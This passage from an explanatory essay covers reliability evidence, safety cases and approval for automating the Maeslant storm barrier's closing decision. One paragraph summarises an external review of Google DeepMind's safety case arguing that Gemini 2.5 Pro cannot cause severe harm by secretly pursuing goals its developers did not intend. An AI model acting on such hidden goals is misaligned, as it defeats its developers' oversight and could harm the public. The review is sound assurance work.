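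For repairs, Waasdorp calculated a median failure probability of 0.004 with a highly trained team, 0.01 with an average one and 0.09 with a poorly trained one. These results come closest to the claimed range from a 50 percent reduction to a tenfold increase. The calculation scales the barrier's whole failure probability with human error, which assumes people could repair every fault. But the tree gives 0.07 with no repairs, so a poorly trained team could reach 0.09 only by causing additional failures. Training clearly matters, but 0.07 is the more plausible worst case for a team that merely fails to repair anything.

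Waasdorp gives no figure for ageing because nobody has collected enough data on how long the components last. Rijkswaterstaat already updates the failure rates of some worn components every year, based on experts' estimates. Better records could show that components last longer than the experts assumed, which would lower the PFD.

Waasdorp describes the estimates as indicative and warns against using them for decisions. The findings about missing records, unverified repairs and an untraceable model are stronger than the estimates, and they agree with Mooyaart's separate findings.

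### Hidden faults wait for a test

A pump that breaks while idle, unlike one that breaks while running, may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use it. The chance that it will be broken when needed therefore depends on how often staff test it.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and staff test the pump every T hours, repairing it at once if necessary. If a storm comes t hours after a test, the chance that the pump has broken since then is about λt. The storm can come at any time between 0 and T, so the average is

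PFD ≈ λT / 2.

With a fault rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one fault in 114 years, testing once a year (T = 8,760 hours) gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044. Testing once a month (T = 730 hours) gives 0.00037, about one-twelfth of that.

Testing more often makes a large difference in a system with many parts. If a closure needed 100 such components, with no spares, at least one would be broken in 36 percent of closures with yearly tests and 3.6 percent with monthly tests. The second-best improvement on the list by Mooyaart's experts was to test one of the barrier's systems every month instead of every four months.

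The formula assumes that the test reveals every fault. Staff test the Maeslant barrier every month but close it only once a year. If the monthly tests revealed 80 percent of a component's hidden faults and the yearly closure revealed the rest, its PFD would be

0.8 × 0.00037 + 0.2 × 0.0044 = 0.0012,

three times as high as with complete monthly tests. Some faults may appear only in wind and waves. If storm closures came 16 years apart, a fault that occurs at the same rate but shows up only in a storm would be present in about 13 percent of them. The yearly trial in calm weather would never reveal it, however carefully staff carried it out.

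Longer tests shouldn't necessarily be more frequent. If each test puts the equipment out of action for τ hours and a storm could come at any time, the PFD becomes

λT / 2 + τ / T,

which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). With τ = 10 hours, the best interval is about six months and the PFD is 0.0045. Testing every month would raise it to 0.014, because the equipment would so often be unavailable. Short monthly tests combined with one full closure a year are therefore a sensible compromise. Holding the full closure in calm weather also makes it unlikely that a storm arrives in the middle.

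A test helps only if people then restore the equipment to working order. Waasdorp describes a water pump that failed when staff needed it because maintenance had left a fault and nobody had checked the pump afterward. More frequent maintenance without such checks might have made the pump less reliable.

Repairs also take time, and some require low water. A component that breaks at a rate of λ per hour and takes θ hours to repair is out of service for a fraction λθ of the time. Planners at the Maeslant barrier use a forecasting model to choose safe periods for maintenance. *Assessing a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance* (Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen years of the model's forecasts with measured water levels. In 33.1 percent of cases the model gave a false alarm, predicting that the water might be too high when it wasn't. A higher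 warning threshold would give workers more usable days but miss more high waters.

This is the same trade-off as for the barrier itself. Workers lose a day's work to a needless warning, which can also leave a broken component out of service for longer. A threshold that protects the workers can therefore slightly increase the chance that the barrier stays open.

### The control system needs replacing

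BesW will reach the end of its technical life in 2030. Rijkswaterstaat says the present system doesn't meet the legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity, and is so hard to maintain that improvements don't get made. The agency can't simply buy a newer version. It has tried several conventional types of contract, but none has produced a new system.

The plan is to develop a new BesW between 2025 and 2030 and have the supplier maintain it until 2045. Rijkswaterstaat admits it could not write a complete specification without help from suppliers, and that few people have the necessary knowledge. The agency and the supplier will therefore work out the design together before agreeing on a price for building it.

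Suppliers also have to support their promised failure probability before they win the contract. In *Vervangen Bedienings- en Besturingssysteem Maeslantkering (BESW)* (2025), slides from a meeting with possible bidders, Rijkswaterstaat asks them to do this for both hardware and software by building a small part of the system, covering one function from the operators' controls down to the equipment. This could expose an unworkable design early, but it would reveal little about interactions between functions, through which one broken pump can overload the electricity supply.

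Rijkswaterstaat had planned to replace the hardware and software of BesL and the Hartel barrier's control system for about €32 million, including fifteen years of maintenance. After Adviescollege ICT-toetsing criticised the plan, the minister stopped the tender, as Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2023* (2023) records. The agency will now move the existing software to new hardware and use the extra time to improve the requirements and tests for a later replacement.

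There was a good argument for this. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing reasoned that 25 years of use had probably revealed most of the remaining errors in the old software, whereas a new program would have to be proven from scratch. Rijkswaterstaat had also replaced the hardware of both systems in 2011 and modernised parts of the software without incident. But errors that appear only in severe storms could have gone unnoticed all those years, and software that nobody fully understands becomes harder to move each time.

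### What evidence survives a change

A change to one part doesn't make all the earlier evidence worthless. Engineers have to work out what each piece of evidence was about:

| Change | Evidence that is still useful | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware, same program | Specification and proofs about the program's logic | Tests of timing, wiring and equipment |
| New program, same specification | Specification, test cases, records of the pumps and gates | Proofs and test results for the program |
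| Retrained network or new language model | Proofs about the surrounding rules, unused test cases | All proofs and test results for the model's decisions |

Even unchanged equipment with a good record can fail after a replacement. When Rijkswaterstaat replaces BesW, the contractor will disconnect the existing cables and attach them to new control panels. A pump that has never failed won't start if somebody connects its cable to the wrong terminal. New components also tend to fail more often at first, so function tests need to be more frequent in the months after a replacement. A new system installed just before the storm season would first be needed when its faults are most likely.

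A retrained model can give a different decision for any storm, including one that its predecessor handled correctly, and a higher average score doesn't rule this out. Engineers can limit the uncertainty by running the old and new models on the same storms. If they disagree on a fraction d of demands, then

new PFD ≤ old PFD + d,

because wherever they agree, the new model is wrong only if the old one was.

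Suppose tests have shown that the old model's PFD is below 1 in 1,000. If the two models then agree on 2,995 independent simulated storms, d is also below 1 in 1,000, and the new model's PFD is below 2 in 1,000. Each of the two limits has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90 percent. Nobody needs to know the right decision for these storms to make the comparison. But it counts every disagreement against the new model, even where the new model corrects an old mistake, so experts should examine each disagreement individually.

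The test storms must also stay out of the training data. If engineers retrain the network on every storm it got wrong and then test it on the same storms, it may pass because it has learned those particular cases. After several rounds they need new storms, and because real demands are rare, that means more simulation. A team that retrains once a year therefore needs a new set of tests every year, while evidence about the old BesW could accumulate for decades.

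## Judge whether the evidence justifies handing over the decision

Before a computer takes over the closing decision, someone has to judge whether the proofs, tests, trial closures and fault trees together are good enough. Engineers set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and several leading AI developers now refer to them in their risk frameworks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that their adoption is limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI is contested, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI developers understand them.

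### Claims, arguments and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the computer wrongly leaves the gates open in fewer than 1 in 100 demands". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until a proof, test result or record can support each. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a strict version in which every conclusion must follow from the claims below it.

Most steps in the argument also depend on a condition. For example, success in simulated storms supports a claim about real storms only if the simulator is realistic. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls such a condition a *sideclaim* and recommends that engineers write it down, because much of the remaining doubt usually concerns these conditions.

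A reviewer then looks for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong, and asks what would answer each one. If the reviewer suspects that the 400 test storms are variants of a few originals, a list of the originals would answer that doubt. The engineers must refute each defeater, change the system so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025).

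The number of resolved doubts is a poor measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that records, for example, that engineers have resolved 19 doubts out of 20, but doesn't define how much confidence resolving each one adds. The remaining doubt could be that the simulator is wrong. Small doubts can also add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby would accept ten minor warnings from a code checker more readily than a hundred.

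Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate confidence numerically. Suppose tests make engineers 95 percent confident that a program lacks a certain fault, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90 percent confident. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5 percent. If the engineers are only 90 percent sure that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get just under 90 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent from the tests alone, although adding an analysis can't make the tests worse. Engineers should therefore also calculate the result without the extra evidence.

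Such numbers can mislead people in more serious ways. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. They recommend using numbers only as a supplement to checking the logic and searching for defeaters.

### The problem of confirmation bias

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, as saying that the case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

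Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers confirmation bias a weakness of the safety case method itself. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and Leveson adds in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

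Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past accidents. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises but accept that confirmation bias is a real risk.

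A learned component that makes a rare decision has hardly any past accidents to base rules on, so somebody has to argue from the available evidence that the system is safe. The best protection is to have other people argue that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing structured versions of these opposing arguments, called *counter-cases*.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One step in the argument was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because normal oversight stops everyone else. To test this claim, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. They found the faulty CrowdStrike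 update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in use. The review took six people about four person-months in total. That is little work for a barrier that protects a city, but a lot for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

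### A possibly perfect channel

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and having other parts of the system check them. This makes the safety case easier to build, because the strongest evidence can come from a simple part that engineers fully understand.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, uses a similar principle without a learned component. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its PFD had to be no worse than 10⁻³. A hard-wired backup is so simple that it might contain no design faults at all. Either can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derived a limit for such a pair:

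system PFD ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the PFD of the complex, tested channel and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the limit is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying two PFDs in this way would be wrong, because a difficult storm could make both channels fail. But whether the simple channel has a design fault doesn't depend on the storm. So if the tested channel's PFD and the probability of a fault in the simple channel are both known, a failure of the tested channel in one storm doesn't change the probability that the simple channel has a fault. The formula conservatively assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the tested channel does.

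This is how proof and testing combine: tests supply p_A, and a proof of the simple channel makes a small p_B believable. The limit is valid only under these conditions:

- Either channel can carry out the action without the other.
- The simple channel has never failed a test. A single failure shows that it is imperfect, and the engineers have to replace it.
- "Perfect" means that the channel always does what safety requires. A program that matches a flawed specification, such as that of BOS's DEW function, doesn't qualify.
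- The tests represent real demands, and the testers can recognise a failure. Any doubt about this increases p_A.

The engineers must also add a probability for causes that defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵, which doubles the result to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making either channel ten times better would then only reduce the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

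Assessors may have only limited confidence in their estimates of the two probabilities, p_A and p_B. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is, the claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts add to 15 percent. They can therefore be 85 percent confident that the system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 10⁻⁸. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose PFD is so small that it makes no practical difference.

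### Wrong acts need their own sum

As in any one-of-two design, the channels' wrong-act rates add up:

wrong-act rate ≤ F_A + q_B × F_B.

F_A is the tested channel's wrong-act rate, q_B is the probability that the simple channel has a flaw that can cause wrong acts, and F_B is the simple channel's wrong-act rate if it has such a flaw. If F_A is 0.04 a year, q_B is 10⁻² and F_B is 2 a year, the total rate is F_A + q_B × F_B = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 a year. This exceeds a limit of one wrong act in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The pair could exceed that limit even with a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD), because PFD does not measure how often the pair acts needlessly.

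Littlewood and Rushby consider the two-channel design most suitable for systems with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. A barrier has no safe state, so the simple channel needs strong evidence that it will neither fail to act when needed nor act when not needed.

Even a perfect channel can do harm if it is designed to respond to the wrong condition. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. The readings were correct, but a monitor designed to treat such rates as faulty data reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while.

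The opposite error occurred on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. An independent device could detect the low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

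### One case from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a neural network to forecast storm surges for a barrier like the Maeslant, while a verified program applies the closing rule. The authorities require the decision to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻² and a wrong-act rate below 0.05 a year, both with 95 percent confidence. They define a demand as a tide that would reach at least 3.0 metres. The pumps and gates have separate limits.

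The company supplies a machine-checked proof of the closing rule, 400 simulated demands without a failure, and a replay of ten years of recorded tides without a needless closure. It admits a 10 percent chance that its simulator leaves out an important kind of storm. The reviewer should accept two of the five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program applies the closing rule correctly to every forecast | Proof | Passes | The proof's assumptions, including what happens if no forecast arrives |
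| PFD below 10⁻² in simulated storms | 400 successes | Passes with 98 percent confidence | A list showing that the storms are independent |
| PFD below 10⁻² in real storms | 400 successes, 10 percent doubt about the simulator | Fails with 88 percent confidence | Real storms that the network has never seen, and a second simulator |
| Fewer than one wrong act in 20 years | Ten quiet years in a replay | Fails, because the rate could be 0.30 a year | Thousands of years of synthetic weather |
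| The barrier reopens in time | None | Fails | Tests of reopening |

If every PFD is equally likely before the tests, 400 successes give

1 − 0.99⁴⁰¹ = 0.982,

or 98.2 percent confidence that the PFD in simulated storms is below 10⁻². This assumes 400 independent storms. If they were really ten versions each of 40 storms, the 95 percent limit on the PFD could be as high as 7 percent and the claim would fail.

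The realism of the simulator is a sideclaim in which the company has 90 percent confidence, so confidence for real storms is

0.9 × 0.982 = 0.884.

Running more simulated storms can't fix this, because even a million successes would leave the company's confidence at 90 percent. To pass with the existing 400 storms, the company has to reduce its doubt about the simulator from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

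Results from real storms can reduce this doubt. Suppose the missing kind of storm makes up a tenth of all demands, and the network would miss every storm of that kind. It would then have only a 35 percent chance of handling ten real storms correctly. If it succeeds in all ten, the doubt falls to about 4 percent and overall confidence rises to just under 95 percent.

The record at Hoek van Holland since 1888 has exactly ten storms above 3 metres, so the claim would still narrowly fail. The company probably also trained the network on some of them, since there are so few, and those storms can't count. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests on a simulator with a different surge model, and for tests that add sudden rises like those caused by weather fronts.

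The 400 simulated demands provide no evidence about wrong acts, because closing was correct in all of them. Ten years without a needless closure support only an upper limit of 0.30 a year, which is six times too high. Sixty such years would be enough, but even faultless software, at the rate of 0.011 a year calculated earlier, would have a 48 percent chance of causing at least one needless closure in that time.

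It would be better to measure the rate over a much longer period. At this rate, the 6,282 years of synthetic weather that van den Brink and de Goederen assembled would contain about 70 needless closures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12 percent if the weather is realistic. If a demand began at 3.6 metres instead, the rate would be 0.046 a year, so close to the limit that even 6,282 years might not be enough to show whether the system meets it.

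### When the evidence falls short

The company should first gather evidence that addresses the failed claims. It can run the synthetic weather on a computer, but it can't produce more real storms, so the claim about real storms may remain unresolved for years.

An independent channel would help even if the doubt about the simulator is justified, which would put the network's PFD at about 10 percent. If a simple gauge-based trigger has a 5 percent chance of being imperfect, the pair's PFD is at most 0.5 percent plus common causes, which could meet the target. But to count as perfect, the trigger would have to close the gates in time in every dangerous storm, so it would need a low threshold. At the frequencies in Kroos's storm report, the sea peaks between 2.6 and 3.0 metres about 0.4 times a year, so a trigger at 2.6 metres would close the barrier needlessly at eight times the limit on needless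 closures.

Narrowing the network's authority is more promising. BOS could keep its own forecast, and the network could order extra closures but not cancel any that BOS orders. As long as the network can't interfere with BOS, it then can't cause a wrong hold that BOS alone would have avoided. The company would have to show only that the network's extra closures don't push the total over the wrong-act limit. BOS would also keep control of reopening, for which the company has no evidence.

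The authorities could also reduce the harm of a failure, for instance by raising the dikes. This costs far more than testing, but higher dikes hold back water no matter why the gates stayed open, even if the cause was a kind of storm nobody thought of. Earlier warnings to the port would make needless closures less harmful.

Accepting a weaker target can be reasonable if the authorities do it openly and check the consequences, as Rijkswaterstaat did when it loosened the Maeslant barrier's limit. Here, doubling the permitted PFD to 2 percent would raise confidence only from 88.4 to 90 percent, because nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the simulator. The authorities would instead have to accept lower confidence and explain why a 12 percent chance of missing the target is tolerable.

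The authorities could also leave the decision with people, but only after assessing them by the same standard. A team that practised on one realistic storm a month would need about 25 years to achieve the 299 successes needed to show a PFD below 10⁻². The authorities could test the team and the network on the same random sample of storms and compare both kinds of error. If there isn't enough evidence for either, keeping people in charge may still be sensible because their mistakes are more familiar, but nobody should call that option proven.

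In this case, it is probably best to let the network add closures once tests on synthetic weather show that it rarely adds unnecessary ones, and to leave all other decisions with BOS while evidence from real storms accumulates.

### Who accepts the risk

The company shouldn't accept the risk on the public's behalf, because it gains from approval. The reviewer shouldn't either, because approving a system may make a reviewer reluctant to look for its faults. For a Dutch barrier, the minister responsible for flood protection is a better choice, because parliament can hold a minister to account. The port and the towns along the river should help set the limit for wrong acts, since they bear most of the resulting harm.

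Whoever signs also has to understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this understanding is becoming less certain as decisions get faster and AI tools write convincing documents that nobody has fully grasped. They propose that decision-makers state in writing that they understand enough, and list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Others can then test whether the decision-makers can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it.

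An examiner could ask the minister what the barrier's computer would do if the forecast stopped arriving during a storm, or why another million simulated storms wouldn't help. Barrett and colleagues devised tests like these for an invented robotics company but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well they reveal a lack of understanding. A minister could also pass by memorising the answers, so the examiner should include questions that the case doesn't answer directly.

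### When to withdraw approval

Approval should come with an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend stating in the case itself how long it remains valid and which observations would invalidate it. Choosing these events in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later. For the invented barrier, they could include:

- *One wrong hold at a real demand.* If the PFD were below 10⁻², the chance of this at any one demand would be less than 1 percent.
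- *Two wrong acts within five years.* At a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of this is under 3 percent.
- *Unexpectedly large forecast errors.* If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, only about two tides a year should differ from the forecast by more than 60 centimetres. Ten in a year would be a strong warning, long before a dangerous storm.
- *A change to the network or its inputs.* This includes retraining it and switching to a new version of the weather model that supplies its wind data.
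- *Any fault in a channel that engineers had assumed to be perfect.*
- *A change in the surroundings*, such as a higher sea level or weaker dikes, that makes the old targets too lax.

These events justify suspending the approval until somebody has investigated, even though some will be false alarms. A single missed storm could be bad luck, but relying on the system during the investigation could expose the city to the next one.

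If the authorities withdraw approval, something else must decide whether to close the barrier at the next high tide, even if engineers are still investigating the network. The authorities therefore have to keep BOS maintained and its operators trained for as long as they might need to return to it. They also have to decide whether a suspended system may finish a closure it has already begun, because changing control while the gates are moving could cause the failure they want to prevent.
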